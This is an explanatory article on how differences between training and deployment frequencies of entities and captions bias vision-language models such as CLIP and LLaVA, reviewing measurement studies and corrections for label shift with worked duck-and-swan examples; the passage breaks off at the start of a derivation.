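# Shifts in entity and caption frequency between training and deployment: their effect on vision-language models and how to correct for them

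## How training frequencies enter a model's scores

A vision-language model is trained on images paired with text and can score, choose or write text for an image. The pairs come largely from the web, where a few subjects appear in a great many captions and many others appear rarely. A model's training distribution is the mix of images and texts it learned from, and its deployment distribution is the mix it is used on. When the two differ, the model's scores can favour what was common in training over what the image shows.

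Ecologists have this problem with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph passing animals. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, followed 546 camera traps and found that both the mix of species and the backgrounds change markedly between successive intervals of about a month, as seasons turn and animals migrate. A shop that matches customers' photos to its stock has a similar problem, since no shop sells things in the same proportions as they appear on the web. So does anyone who ranks captions for generated images, because people often ask image generators for scenes that few photographs show. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, give a mild example in which people are posing in a kitchen, but a model may prefer a caption that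 says they are cooking, only because that sentence is slightly more common in text.

### How a contrastive model scores an image

A contrastive model, of which OpenAI's CLIP is the standard example, has one network for images and another for text. Each network turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers you can picture as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. The score of an image and a text is the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Training adjusts both networks on batches of image-caption pairs so that each image scores high with its own caption and low with the other captions in the batch.

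Such a model can then choose among class names without any labelled examples of the task, so the procedure is called zero-shot classification. The user writes each class as a text, such as "a photo of a duck" or "a photo of a swan". The model computes the cosine similarity between the image and each text, multiplies it by a constant and applies a softmax, which exponentiates every score and divides each result by their total so that they add up to 1. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) gives the constant for CLIP as 100. A constant this large turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. If the swan text has a similarity of 0.261 and the duck text 0.250, their scores differ by 1.1 after multiplication. Since e to the power 1.1 is about 3, the softmax gives swan 75% and duck 25%.

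This calculation has no term for class frequency. Many classifiers have a bias term, a learned number for each class that can end up higher for common classes. The zero-shot classifier in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, has none, so any effect of frequency on its class scores must come through the embeddings. OpenAI also evened out the training data to some extent by collecting image-text pairs through search queries and keeping at most 20,000 per query. That cap reduces the number of examples of the most common subjects but adds none of the rare ones.

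### How a generative model scores a caption

A generative model, in the sense used here, assigns a probability to each next word of a text given an image; BLIP and LLaVA are examples. To score a finished caption t for an image i, one multiplies the probabilities of its words, each conditional on the image and on the words before it:

P(t|i) = P(word 1 | i) × P(word 2 | word 1, i) × P(word 3 | words 1 and 2, i) × …

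Suppose that for some photo the model gives "a" a probability of 0.5 as the first word, "white" 0.1 as the second and "duck" 0.3 as the third. "A white duck" then scores 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.015. If "swan" has a probability of 0.1 as the third word, "a white swan" scores 0.005. Real models work with tokens, which can be pieces of words. Since the whole caption already exists, the model can compute all the factors in parallel, so scoring a caption is faster than writing one. Lin and colleagues build their matching score this way, but they average the logarithms of the factors over the length of the caption so that long captions don't score lower merely because they have more factors.

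Even with the image covered up, "a white" is likelier to continue with "duck" than with "swan" if the training captions mention ducks more often. Bayes' rule separates that contribution from the contribution of the image:

P(t|i) = P(t) × P(i|t) / P(i)

P(t) is the prior, the probability of the caption before seeing the image. For whole captions, it is called the language prior. P(i|t) is the image likelihood, the probability of this image among all the images that the caption fits. P(i) is the same for every candidate caption, so it drops out of the comparison. Training frequency enters through the prior, which is part of any correctly learned P(t|i).

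### The duck and the swan

In this example, ducks outnumber swans 9 to 1 in the training set, and a new photo shows a distant white bird on the water. A photo like this one is three times as likely if the bird is a swan as if it is a duck. The percentages in the third column are invented, and only their ratio matters.

| Bird | Training images | Share that look like the photo | Images that look like it |
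|---|---|---|---|
| Duck | 900 | 2% | 18 |
| Swan | 100 | 6% | 6 |

Of the 24 training images that look like the photo, 18 (75%) show ducks. In odds, the prior is 9 to 1 for duck and the likelihood ratio is 3 to 1 for swan, so the posterior is 9 to 3, or 3 to 1, for duck. A generative model that had learned the training distribution perfectly would give duck a probability of 75%, although the evidence from the image alone favors swan.

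The model's 75% probability for a duck is correct on the training distribution. But at a lake with as many swans as ducks, the prior is even, so the probability depends only on the likelihood, and the same photo has a 75% probability of showing a swan. To correct the model's output, we would need to rescale each bird's probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its training frequency.

Real generative models seem to favour the common caption even more than this arithmetic predicts. Lin and colleagues tested BLIP on 1,000 image-caption pairs from its own training data, so there was no shift to correct. Using its generative score, BLIP picked the right image for a given caption 93.1% of the time, but the right caption for a given image only 37.1% of the time. A caption's prior is the same for every image, so it cannot affect the choice between images, but it gives common captions an advantage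 when the model chooses between captions. Lin and colleagues speculate that the gap comes from modelling error. Averaging over caption length may also contribute, since the averaged score is no longer P(t|i). In either case, 75% is best read as an ideal model's output, and a real model's could well be higher.

### Why an ideal contrastive model would pick the swan

What a contrastive model learns is closer to pointwise mutual information, or PMI, the logarithm of how much more often two things occur together than they would if they were independent. If one caption in ten mentions a duck and one image in twenty shows a pond, independence would put both in 0.5% of pairs; if they in fact share 2%, the PMI is log 4. For a caption and an image the definition comes to

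PMI(t, i) = log [ P(t, i) / (P(t) × P(i)) ] = log [ P(i|t) / P(i) ]

and the prior P(t) has cancelled. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) takes PMI as the optimal similarity for the kind of training objective that CLIP uses. The way training works makes this plausible. A caption about ducks turns up often as the right partner of an image, but it turns up just as disproportionately among the wrong partners in the batch, and the two effects offset each other.

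For the photo of the white bird, P(i) is 24 in 1,000, or 0.024. The PMI is ln(0.02/0.024) = −0.18 for duck and ln(0.06/0.024) = 0.92 for swan, a difference of 1.1, which the softmax converts to a 75% probability for swan. *A Mathematical Perspective On Contrastive Learning* (2025) uses Bayes' rule to reach the same interpretation, that zero-shot classification picks the most probable label assuming that all labels have equal prior probability. So the ideal contrastive model is right at the lake with equal numbers of ducks and swans and wrong on its own training distribution, while the ideal generative model is the reverse.

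Actual contrastive models do not behave this way. *OTTER* (Shin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that two versions of CLIP made uneven predictions on a dataset of pet photos in which every breed is about equally frequent, with Abyssinian and Persian cats as examples. It attributes this to unbalanced pretraining data. Uneven predictions alone do not prove that explanation, because a breed that resembles another will also be predicted too often or too rarely, whatever its frequency. But they do rule out treating CLIP's softmax as a clean likelihood with an even prior. A given contrastive model's prior therefore has to be measured, because it cannot be derived from the formula.

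### Label shift, covariate shift and calibration

The step from the training set to the lake relied on the assumption that swans look the same in both and only the numbers have changed. Under this assumption, called label shift, class or caption frequencies change while P(image given label) stays the same. In a pneumonia outbreak, for instance, more patients have the disease, but X-rays of pneumonia look the same as before. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) also uses the older name, prior probability shift. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a classifier trained when 0.1% of patients had pneumonia, which in January suddenly labels 5% of them positive. They suspect that the true rate is even higher, because the outdated prior makes the classifier less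 likely to label uncertain cases positive. Lin and colleagues make the same assumption for captions, where a "white duck" looks the same in training and deployment but its frequency may differ. They call this a strong assumption.

Under covariate shift, the converse of label shift, the mix of images changes while P(label given image) stays the same. For example, a shop may start to accept phone snapshots alongside its studio pictures, but a snapshot of a kettle should still be labeled "kettle". For the ambiguous bird, the answer depends on which shift we assume. If label shift has made the two birds equally common, the photo has a 75% probability of showing a swan. Under covariate shift, it still has a 75% probability of showing a duck, however many such photos arrive. The choice hardly matters for a sharp close-up. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that both assumptions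 can hold at once when the input fully determines the label.

A model is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the photos to which a calibrated model assigns a 75% probability of duck, three in four show ducks. Calibration depends on the distribution as well as the model. For example, if the ideal generative model is used unchanged at the lake, only one in four of the photos it scores at 75% shows a duck. Many corrections for label shift assume calibration on the training distribution, as do Shin and colleagues in their main theorem.

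It is hard to tell how far recent models satisfy that assumption, because the available tests mostly measure the confidence that a model states in words beside its answer. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found that most vision-language models overstate this confidence, with OpenAI's o3 a consistent exception. A stated "90% sure" may differ from the P(t|i) obtained by multiplying word probabilities, so the result is a reason for caution about the corrections but does not test them directly.

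### A wrong prior and a poorly learned appearance

In the swan example so far, the model's likelihoods were correct and only its prior did not match the lake. This kind of error is the easier one to correct, because the existing scores can be adjusted for the new frequencies without retraining the model. Shin and colleagues think it is common in zero-shot classification, where the correct class tends to receive a fairly high probability but classes common in pretraining have inflated scores.

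Now suppose that 100 swans were too few for the model to learn to tell a distant swan from a distant duck. Its likelihood for the photo is then the same for both birds, instead of 3 to 1 in favor of swan, and with the training prior it gives duck 90%. With the correct prior for the lake, it gives each bird 50%, whereas a model that could distinguish them would give swan 75%. No choice of prior recovers the missing information, because the same prior applies to every photo. This second harm calls for better training data or outside examples of the rare entity. According to *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), earlier camera-trap models had low and erratic recall for species with fewer than 500 training images, though the paper's own model for UK wildlife, which started from open pretrained weights, worked with an average of about 150 image crops per species.

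With two classes, a wrong prior can be told apart from a poorly learned appearance by checking how the model ranks a small labelled sample. A wrong prior multiplies the odds of swan by the same factor in every photo, which leaves their order unchanged. Photos of swans still tend to get higher swan scores than photos of ducks, even if none reaches 50%. If the model has learned the appearance poorly, the ranking gets worse, with more duck photos scoring above swan photos.

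*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five large recent models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1) on pictures of familiar things with one detail altered, such as a chicken with three legs or an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. All five models scored 100% on the unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, they counted correctly 17.05% of the time on average, and 75.70% of their answers matched common knowledge instead of the image.

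That looks like a prior overriding the visual evidence, and *CounterCount* (2026) describes it that way, tracing the prior to the language model inside the vision-language model. The perfect score on ordinary pictures is weaker support than it seems, because a model can answer "two legs" for a chicken from memory without counting. Better evidence is that accuracy rose by 21.09 points when Vo and colleagues masked out the background. The models had at least some ability to count, which the familiar background had suppressed. Most answers were still wrong, so some of the errors may be failures of perception.

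Tests on Qwen3-VL, a newer open model, also found both kinds of error. *VL-Calibration* (2026) reports a manual review of 1,000 answers. In some of the confident mistakes, a prior had overridden the image, but more of them rested on visual details the model had misperceived or made up.

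## Measuring how accuracy depends on training frequency

To find out whether a model does worse on rare things, one can count how often each thing occurs in the training data and compare the counts with the model's accuracy on each thing. Counting is the hard step, because a training set may hold hundreds of millions of images and nobody has checked whether the captions describe them. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) developed a counting method in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* and applied it to five public training sets, the largest with about 400 million image-caption pairs.

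### How to count a concept

Udandarao and colleagues drew the concepts to count from 27 evaluation datasets rather than from the training data. They collected class names and the nouns in captions and image-generation prompts, then dropped any that appeared in fewer than five test examples. This left 4,029 concepts, most of them objects, but also actions such as brushing teeth and places such as an abbey.

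They then searched the captions and the images separately. For the captions, they reduced each word to its dictionary form, so that "swans" counted as "swan", and built an index listing the captions that contain each word. If a concept's name had several words, they kept only the captions listed under all of them. For the images, they used RAM++, a model that tags pictures from a given list of concepts. It uses short descriptions of the concepts written by GPT-4 (a tench, for instance, is a greenish or brownish freshwater fish with reddish fins) and outputs the probability that each concept is in the picture. They counted a concept as present if its probability was above 0.7.

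An image-caption pair counts toward a concept's frequency only if the caption mentions the concept and the tagger finds it in the image. For example, if 1,000 captions mention a swan, the tagger finds swans in 1,500 images, and 600 pairs meet both conditions, the frequency of "swan" is 600.

The double search is needed because captions often don't match their images. The image and caption had no concept in common in about 5% of pairs in LAION-400M, which was collected from web pages, and in 36% of pairs in YFCC-15M, which consists of Flickr photos. A manual check of 200 pairs from each set gave similar rates of 7% and 40.5%. People on Flickr often write about the occasion rather than what the picture shows.

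### Where the count goes wrong

Requiring both a caption match and an image tag excludes many false matches, but it also excludes some true ones. The index matches only the concept's own words, so a photo captioned "our new couch" isn't counted for "sofa", even if the tagger detects the sofa. Parashar and colleagues avoid this in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) by counting synonyms too. The tagger also misses some objects. Udandarao and colleagues chose a strict threshold of 0.7 because they cared more about avoiding wrong tags than about finding every correct image.

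Ambiguous words inflate the count if the tagger can't tell their meanings apart. A caption with the word "crane", for example, may be about a bird or a machine in a harbour. In two of the smaller training sets, Udandarao and colleagues found that accuracy falls somewhat for concepts with more than 10,000 occurrences. They suspect that ambiguity explains this drop. Many of these concepts are words with several meanings, such as "watch", "bear" and "fly". Others, such as "dog", are so broad that accuracy depends heavily on which pictures are in the test.

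Low counts are the least reliable. A concept with a count of zero may still be in the training data under another name, or in images whose captions don't mention it. Udandarao and colleagues left such concepts out of their main plots for this reason, but they also report accuracy on them, which can be surprisingly high. The difference between 0 and 5 occurrences probably means little, while the difference between 50 and 5,000 is likely to be real.

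### A straight line on a logarithmic scale

Udandarao and colleagues compared their counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators such as Stable Diffusion. They tested the CLIP models on 17 classification datasets and on two retrieval datasets, where the task is to find the caption for a given image or the image for a given caption. They sorted the concepts into bins by frequency, averaged the performance in each bin, and plotted the averages against the logarithm of frequency. In all 16 of their main plots, the averages fell close to a straight line. They still did when the prompts were worded differently, and when concepts were counted only in captions or only in images.

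The table gives the classification accuracy (%) of CLIP models. All use the same medium-sized image network (ViT-B/16), except the model in the last row, which uses a larger one (ViT-L/14). The bin averages are from Udandarao and colleagues. The last column is the difference in accuracy between the 1–10 and 1,000–10,000 bins, divided by the three steps between them.

| Training set | Count of 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 | Points per tenfold increase |
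|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 4.3 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 27.5 | 39.2 | 9.1 |
| CC-12M | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 | 10.5 |
| YFCC-15M | 20.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 | 7.0 |
| LAION-400M | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 | 6.2 |
| LAION-400M, larger network | 60.4 | 58.9 | 62.4 | 67.6 | 76.7 | 5.9 |

A log-linear relation has the form

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(count)

where b is the gain that goes with a tenfold increase in the count. For the medium-sized model trained on LAION-400M, b is about 6 points. Suppose three birds have 50, 500 and 5,000 matched pairs in the training set. We would expect the second to score 6 points higher than the first, and the third 6 points higher than the second. But the first step corresponds to 450 additional pairs and the second to 4,500. A doubling is worth slightly less than 2 points at any level. This is what Udandarao and colleagues mean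 when they write that models need exponentially more data for linear improvements.

The line summarizes individual steps that vary in size, which for the same model are 5.0, 4.2 and 9.4 points. It also can't continue indefinitely, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.

More importantly, the line compares different concepts with each other, and common and rare concepts may differ in ways other than frequency. Adding 450 photos of the first bird therefore might not raise its accuracy by 6 points. For example, a common concept is more likely to have near-copies of the test images in the training data. To check whether this explained the trend, Udandarao and colleagues took a deduplicated version of LAION-400M with 200 million pairs and removed the 50 million most similar to the test images. A CLIP model trained on the remaining 150 million was much less accurate overall, but its accuracy still rose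 with the logarithm of frequency. According to their appendix, they measured similarity to ImageNet's validation images, so the control is strongest for ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, and weaker for the other datasets. The trend also held for models trained on SynthCI-30M, a set of 30 million artificial images and captions with a different mix of concepts.

Neither control accounts for how hard the concepts are to recognize. Many rare concepts, such as the Airbus A310 and the A300B4, are also hard to tell apart, whereas common ones tend to be broad and distinctive. The same problem affects *Let It Wag!*, the test set that Udandarao and colleagues built from 290 of the rarest concepts on their list. It has about 130,000 images from Flickr and two search engines. The team used only images dated after January 2023, to limit overlap with training data, and checked them by hand.

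All 40 CLIP models tested did worse on *Let It Wag!*, the set of rare concepts, than on ImageNet. The paper reports a gap of up to 20 points, but its full results contain larger ones. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16, for example, scored 68.3% on ImageNet and 37.9% on *Let It Wag!*. Some of that 30-point gap must come from the difficulty of telling similar classes apart, since the rare set is full of finches, warblers and aircraft variants. A fairer comparison would set the rare warblers against common birds that are equally hard to distinguish. The counts used to select the rare concepts are also rough. According to the appendix, concepts with a count of zero were removed, yet it lists the red-necked grebe with a count of zero.

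### CLIP compared with an ordinary classifier

In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report a result that at first seems to contradict this. For the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they computed the rank correlation between how often a class occurs in the training captions and how accurately the model recognises it. The correlation was weaker for CLIP than for ordinary classifiers, which learn from fixed class labels, and it shrank as the training sets grew. In their controlled runs on a small set of captioned ImageNet photos, the correlations ranged from roughly 0.25 to 0.55 across all the variants they trained.

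The two findings are compatible because averaging over many classes before computing a correlation makes the correlation stronger. Suppose accuracy rises by 6 points for each tenfold increase in frequency, and frequencies typically vary by a factor of ten around their middle value. Suppose also, for illustration, that classes typically differ by 25 points for unrelated reasons, such as how distinctive they look. The correlation across single classes is then only 6/√(6² + 25²) = 0.23. If we group classes of similar frequency into bins of 100 and average each bin, the unrelated differences shrink from 25 points to 2.5, and the correlation rises to about 0.92. Frequency can therefore have a clear effect on average and still be a poor guide to accuracy on a particular class, so anyone who needs to know how a model will do on one class should test it on that class.

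Wen and colleagues also offer a plausible explanation for why CLIP tolerates imbalance. An ordinary classifier chooses among all classes at every training step, while CLIP only has to pick the right caption from those in the batch. In the captioned ImageNet set, a batch of 1,024 pairs covers about 600 of the 1,000 classes, and the share is smaller for web data, which has far more classes. So when the right answer is a rare class, many of the common classes that could draw the prediction towards them are missing from the batch. To test this, they trained an ordinary classifier to choose from a random subset of classes at each step. With about 100 classes in the subset, its bias towards common classes fell to about the level of a CLIP model trained on captions made from class names. Training CLIP on more descriptive captions reduced its dependence on frequency further.

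They also counted how often each model predicted each class, which helps distinguish the two kinds of error in the duck and swan example, a wrong prior and a poorly learned appearance. For CLIP models trained on large web datasets, this count was almost unrelated to the class's training frequency. Across ImageNet, the classes that CLIP predicts too often are not generally the common ones, although Shin and colleagues had attributed its uneven predictions on pet photos to unbalanced pretraining data. Dividing CLIP's scores by training frequency would therefore correct for a bias that CLIP barely has. It is safer to measure which classes a given model overpredicts than to infer them from training counts.

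Frequency leaves large differences in accuracy between classes unexplained. Wen and colleagues suspect that ImageNet itself is part of the cause, since it has both a "sunglass" class and a "sunglasses" class, which no amount of training data will separate. They found that models trained on 400 million pairs or more mostly confuse a class with its few nearest neighbours, while models trained on 12 to 15 million pairs have trouble telling the classes they do badly on from most others.

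### Unusual combinations of common things

A vision-language model may find a swan harder to recognise in a library than on a lake, even if its training data contains plenty of swans. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) tested this using pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words appear in the same caption with how often they would if they occurred independently. PMI can therefore distinguish pairs that are unusual as combinations from pairs that are rare only because their individual words are rare.

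Qu and Xie computed the PMI of pairs drawn from 21,718 words in LAION-400M captions. They selected 200,000 pairs in which exactly one word belonged to an ImageNet class and had a language model write a caption for each pair, such as one that places a blueberry muffin on a marksman's rifle. They generated images from these captions with the image generator Flux, then had a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M identify the ImageNet class in each image. The model's accuracy rose with PMI (r = 0.97) and was 14 points higher for the 5% of images with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. This correlation, too, can only describe averages over many images, because the answer for a single image is either right or wrong, and a 14-point gap is far too small to produce a correlation of 0.97 between single answers and PMI.

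The image generator is a weak point of this experiment, as Qu and Xie acknowledge. Flux was also trained on images that rarely show muffins on rifles, so it may draw such scenes badly. Their second experiment largely avoids this problem by using real ImageNet photos, with a picture of another object pasted at a random spot and covering at most 10% of the image. The generator no longer drew the main object, and because the position was random, usual and unusual pasted objects should hide equal amounts of it. The gap was still 10 points, with r = 0.75. This is good evidence that an unexpected second object can lower CLIP's accuracy on an object it otherwise recognises.

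They also tried to fix the model by fine-tuning it on pasted images. On new pasted images, the gap fell from 10 points to 1. On the generated images, however, the relation between accuracy and PMI was about the same as after fine-tuning on unedited photos. Perhaps the model had learned to ignore small pasted rectangles, which doesn't help when the object is part of the scene. Anyone who tries this fix should test it on images made differently from the training images.

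The pattern also appears in LLaVA-1.5, a generative model that combines CLIP's image network with a language model. Qu and Xie trained a version that uses a CLIP model whose training data they could search, and averaged the PMI over the words in each question and its correct answer. Accuracy differed between the 5% of questions with the highest average PMI and the 5% with the lowest. The difference was 15 points for both questions about text in images and open-ended questions about photos, and 4 points for yes/no questions.

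They trace this to the image network, but the language model is another possible source. If the words of a question and its answer often appear together, the answer is easier to guess without the image. Testing a blind model, which receives only the question, would show how much of the gap comes from guessing.

Qu and Xie also report that LLaVA tends to answer "yes" when the things in the question often occur together, regardless of what the image shows. They found that the rate of "yes" answers rises with PMI (r = 0.77), but they measured this only on questions whose correct answer is "yes". A model that was simply better at recognising familiar combinations would produce the same result. To establish a bias, they would also need to show that, when a combination isn't in the picture, the model wrongly answers "yes" more often if the combination is familiar.

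### New combinations in ordinary photos

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable view of CLIP in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*. They used the counting procedure of Udandarao and colleagues to find retrieval examples whose objects each appear individually in the training data but never all together. When searching for images by caption, CLIP did about as well on these examples as on combinations it had seen, and it did slightly worse when searching for captions by image.

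Wiedemer and colleagues could also predict success from the frequencies of the individual objects. For each example, they took the geometric mean of these frequencies (the nth root of the product of n frequencies). They then fitted a curve to predict the probability that the right match was among the top ten results. The geometric mean gives a rare object a lot of weight. If one object has a frequency of 100 and another of 1,000,000, the geometric mean is 10,000, while the ordinary average is about 500,000. They chose it because they assumed that the model must recognise each object independently, so the chances of success multiply. They conclude that CLIP learns objects separately and can recombine them, and that the rarest object in a scene limits performance.

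This seems to conflict with the muffin on the rifle because the two papers define "unusual" differently. Wiedemer and colleagues include an example in their test if no training pair contains all of its objects at once. A photo of a man, a dog, a frisbee and an umbrella could qualify even if every two of these objects appear together thousands of times. By Qu and Xie's measure, such a photo could be quite ordinary. Wiedemer and colleagues also took their photos from two standard collections of everyday scenes, which contain few combinations as strange as a muffin on a rifle.

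Some combinations counted as unseen probably did appear in the training data. The procedure counts an object only if the caption mentions it, and captions leave out most of the background. For searches that start from an image, 89–98% of the examples counted as unseen combinations, compared with 17–44% for searches that start from a caption. Wiedemer and colleagues attribute the difference to background objects that captions mention inconsistently.

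The tasks also differ. In retrieval, every object in the scene helps to identify the right match, and the model succeeds if it ranks that match in the top ten. In Qu and Xie's classification test, only one of the two objects is the correct answer, the other is a distraction, and the model has one attempt. A model could therefore find the photo of the muffin on the rifle from its full caption but label it "bakery" when asked for one class.

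Both results can be right, because accuracy may depend on how common each object is and, separately, on whether the objects appear together more often than their individual frequencies predict. To find out how much each matters, one could fit a single model of accuracy on the same set of images, using both the individual frequencies and the PMI of each pair. Wiedemer and colleagues name pairwise co-occurrence as an open question for scenes with more than two objects. If individual frequencies are the main problem in a deployed model, a few thousand examples of each rare object could help, but if pairs matter a lot, there are quickly too many combinations to collect.

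### When the training data are closed

Most companies do not publish their training data, so users of commercial models need a substitute for the counts. For a model trained on web data, an open web dataset is a reasonable choice. Udandarao and colleagues found that concept frequencies in four open datasets correlate at 0.63 to 0.97, although the datasets differ greatly in size and filtering. Qu and Xie tested the substitution on a LLaVA model built on OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data are secret, by computing PMI from LAION-400M. The gaps were 10 and 13 points, and the plots looked almost the same as those for the model whose data they knew. The substitution will work less well if the developer has evened out the frequencies or added a lot of material from other sources.

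Word frequencies in text are a cruder substitute. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) used them to study Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open model Qwen2.5-VL, both from 2025. They showed the models 45 videos of people expressing each of eleven emotions, and compared the results with how often the emotion's name appears in Google Books. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most examples of a class and rarely applies the label wrongly. Gemini scored 0.60 on happiness, 0.26 on disappointment and 0.09 on helplessness. Qwen scored 0.54, 0.07 and 0 on the same emotions. The correlation between F1 score and English word frequency was 0.79 for Gemini and 0.80 for Qwen.

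With only eleven emotions, these correlations are uncertain. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.37 to 0.94 for Gemini's. The word counts also come from books rather than web captions, and Agarwal and colleagues call them a non-causal proxy. Helplessness may be harder to see on a face than happiness. The researchers report that two specialised classifiers without a language model, fine-tuned on a set of emotion videos with uneven class sizes, had much the same weaknesses. One scored 0.70 on happiness and 0.18 on contempt. They take this as a sign that unbalanced data caused the weaknesses in both cases, but the same weaknesses would also appear if some emotions were harder to recognise.

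The direction of the mistakes is better evidence. The models often labelled disappointment as sadness but almost never sadness as disappointment. Agarwal and colleagues point out that if the two emotions merely looked alike, the models should confuse them in both directions. The asymmetry therefore suggests that the models default to the more common label, as we would expect from a prior. This differs from the result for CLIP on ImageNet. If this result holds up, correcting for label frequencies can help generative models more than contrastive ones.

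For named entities, such as people, places and species, popularity can also stand in for training frequency. *Light Up the Shadows* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) measured popularity by click counts from a large Chinese knowledge base. In a manual check of 100 entities, those with fewer clicks also had fewer correct pictures among the top 20 search results, so clicks are at least a rough guide to how many images exist online. The paper then collected about 25,000 entities with low click counts and tested whether models could pick the right picture from 50 candidates. CLIP was right 15% of the time and BLIP 8%, compared with 2% for guessing.

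These scores are low, but they do not show how much accuracy depends on popularity, because the study had no comparison group of popular entities. Some names may also have become unrecognisable when the researchers translated them from Chinese into English. The names do seem to cause some of the errors. When Zhang and colleagues added categories to each name (such as "antelope" for the klipspringer) and trained the model to use them, CLIP's first choice was right 34% of the time.

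Udandarao and colleagues also compared people of different popularity, using an image generator. They asked Stable Diffusion for a headshot of each of 360 public figures, whose names ranged from rare to common in the training captions. Six volunteers compared the results with real photos. The share of accurate portraits again rose with the logarithm of the number of mentions. Difficulty is a less likely explanation for the trend with faces, because there is no obvious reason why obscure people should be harder to draw than famous ones.

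### The effect of scale

Larger models recognise both rare and common concepts better, so the gap between the two can persist. In the results for LAION-400M, moving from the medium-sized image network to the larger one raises accuracy by about 5 to 7 points in every frequency bin except for concepts with a count of zero, where the gain is almost 9. The difference between the 1–10 bin and the 1,000–10,000 bin falls only from 18.6 to 17.8 points. Qu and Xie found that model size had a similarly small effect on the gap for unusual pairs. Across four CLIP models trained on the same data, the gap was 14.8 points for the smallest and 13.4 for the largest. When they used these four as the image network in LLaVA, the largest also had a slightly smaller gap than the smallest.

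Training on a larger dataset seems to improve accuracy even for concepts with the same number of matched pairs. With the same medium-sized image network, a concept with 1 to 10 matched pairs reaches 12% accuracy after training on CC-3M and 52% after training on LAION-400M. Missed occurrences may explain some of the difference, since a larger dataset has more sofas captioned as "couch", which the count for "sofa" leaves out. The model may also learn about a rare finch from the many common finches in the data. Accuracy also rises more slowly with frequency on LAION-400M, by about 6 points per tenfold increase in matched pairs, compared with 9 on CC-3M.

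The gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on *Let It Wag!* varies with the training data, even when the image network has the same design. It is 30 points for OpenAI's data, 24 for Google's WebLI, and 21 for DataComp, an open, filtered dataset. Udandarao and colleagues note that, among high-capacity models, each additional point on ImageNet goes with about 1.6 points on the rare concepts in *Let It Wag!*. The gap therefore narrows as models improve, but the best of the models mentioned here, a large one trained on WebLI, still scored 83% on ImageNet and 67% on the rare concepts.

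*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on newer contrastive models. It tests 194 public models, including SigLIP 2 from 2025, on pictures in which context can mislead. In one test, models must distinguish city cars from country cars, but the background and a nearby object may suggest the wrong answer, as when a pickup truck is next to a traffic light on a city street. The score is the accuracy on the worst of the eight combinations of car type, background and object. Across all models, the number of parameters had a rank correlation of 0.68 with ImageNet accuracy but only 0.05 with this score. For training set size, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.41.

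Models trained on one carefully filtered set of 2 billion pairs averaged 79%, compared with 54% for an unfiltered set of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole difference to filtering, but the two averages cover different models, so architecture may also contribute. They did not count how often concepts appeared in training, so their results concern misleading co-occurrence more than rarity. They agree with Qu and Xie that making the model bigger is a poor remedy.

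### Testing whether frequency is the cause

To test whether rarity itself lowers accuracy, researchers have to change a concept's frequency and keep everything else the same. Wen and colleagues came close to this on a small scale. They took about 450,000 captioned ImageNet photos and cut the rare classes down to one image or none. CLIP trained from scratch on this set failed on those classes. When they repeated the training with a text network taken from an existing CLIP model and kept fixed, accuracy on the same classes improved a great deal, because the text network had already learned from other data how those classes relate to others. A low count in one training set is therefore less damaging if the model can draw on related knowledge, which may be another reason why CLIP models do so well on concepts with a count of zero.

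Agarwal and colleagues intervened at a later stage, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL on about 1,500 videos with equal numbers for each emotion. The model then recognised the rare emotions better and spread its answers more evenly. They conclude that the problem is biased data and not an inability to recognise these emotions. The result shows that the model can learn them, but fine-tuning both evened out the frequencies and trained the model on the task, so either could explain the improvement. Fine-tuning a second copy on the same number of videos with the original, uneven mix would separate the two effects.

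Users who cannot retrain a model can still control for difficulty. They can compare accuracy on the same class across several models whose training sets contain different numbers of examples of it, since a warbler is equally hard to identify whichever dataset a model learned from. The models should have similar overall accuracy, or the comparison will mostly reflect which model is better in general. Users can also train a simple classifier on equal numbers of labelled photos per class and use its accuracy on each class as a measure of difficulty. If a class is rare in the vision-language model's training data, and the model does poorly on it while the classifier does well, rarity is a much more likely explanation than the low count alone would suggest.

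## Deciding which kind of shift has occurred

Suppose we use the duck-and-swan model, which learned from 9 ducks for every swan, at a lake with 3 ducks for every 7 swans. We should correct its scores only under label shift, where ducks and swans each look the same as they did in training and only their proportions have changed. Under covariate shift, we should leave the scores as they are.

### Deriving the correction

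We want P_deploy(t|i), the probability that caption t is right for image i in deployment. Bayes' rule gives

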